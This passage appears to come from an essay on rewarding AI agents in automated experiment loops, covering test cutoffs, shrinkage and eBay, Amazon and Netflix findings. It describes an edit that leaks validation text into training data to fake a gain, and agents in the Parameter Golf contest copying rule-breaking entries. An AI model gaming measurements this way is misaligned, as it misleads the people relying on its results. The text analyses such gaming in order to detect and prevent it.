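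Repeated testing is another reason to use a strict cutoff. Teams at eBay often modified a feature and tested it again. The 2017 analysis found that if the company divided its 45% cutoff by the number of tests, a cutoff of 5%, which allows for nine tests, would be strict enough for 99% of its features. An agent can easily test an idea more than nine times.

Costs also affect how many ideas to test. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that a company should run a few large tests if most of its gains come from typical ideas, and many small tests if most come from rare, huge successes. A small test is enough to detect a huge success, since an improvement of 0.02 nats is ten standard errors even with one seed per arm.

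Sudijono and colleagues found that running many small tests can be best even without fat tails, as long as testing and adoption are free. The worked example is consistent with this finding. The table gives the expected value, in nats, of 16 training runs when the evaluator adopts every change whose shrunken estimate exceeds the cost.

| Cost of adopting a change | One idea, 8 seeds per arm | Eight ideas, 1 seed per arm |
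|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00020 | 0.00074 |
| 0.0003 | 0.00008 | 0.00009 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Amazon, where fewer, more precise tests were associated with a more valuable programme. The Netflix analysis assumes that one decision-maker chooses the tests and that the quality of the ideas doesn't change. At Amazon, the teams chose the tests, and raw scoring had been rewarding them for noise. An evaluator who wants an agent to run many small tests therefore has a greater need for shrinkage, or for fresh data to calculate the reward, than one who wants a few large tests.

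All this points towards a lenient cutoff, or none, for a search loop whose edits are easy to undo, though edits that are hard to undo still need a stricter one. But these arguments are about which edits to adopt, not how to reward the agent. If every edit that passed the cutoff earned a fixed reward, a lenient cutoff would reward half of the agent's worthless ideas. Using a lenient cutoff only for adoption does no harm if the reward is a well-calibrated estimate of the gain.

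### A bad measure under every rule

None of these rules helps if the measured gain is wrong. Suppose an edit leaks validation text into the training data and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on every seed. With 8 seeds per arm, it passes both the significance test and the minimum-effect test. Its lower confidence bound is 0.019, and its shrunken estimate is 0.010, about ten times the shrunken estimate for the solid moderate gain.

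Parameter Golf had this kind of problem. According to OpenAI, some entries that broke the contest's guidelines got unusually strong scores, and other entrants' AI agents copied them and kept developing the same invalid methods. OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard, but a rerun can't show whether a method breaks the rules. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, so the company built an AI system to flag suspicious ones, and people then read the code.
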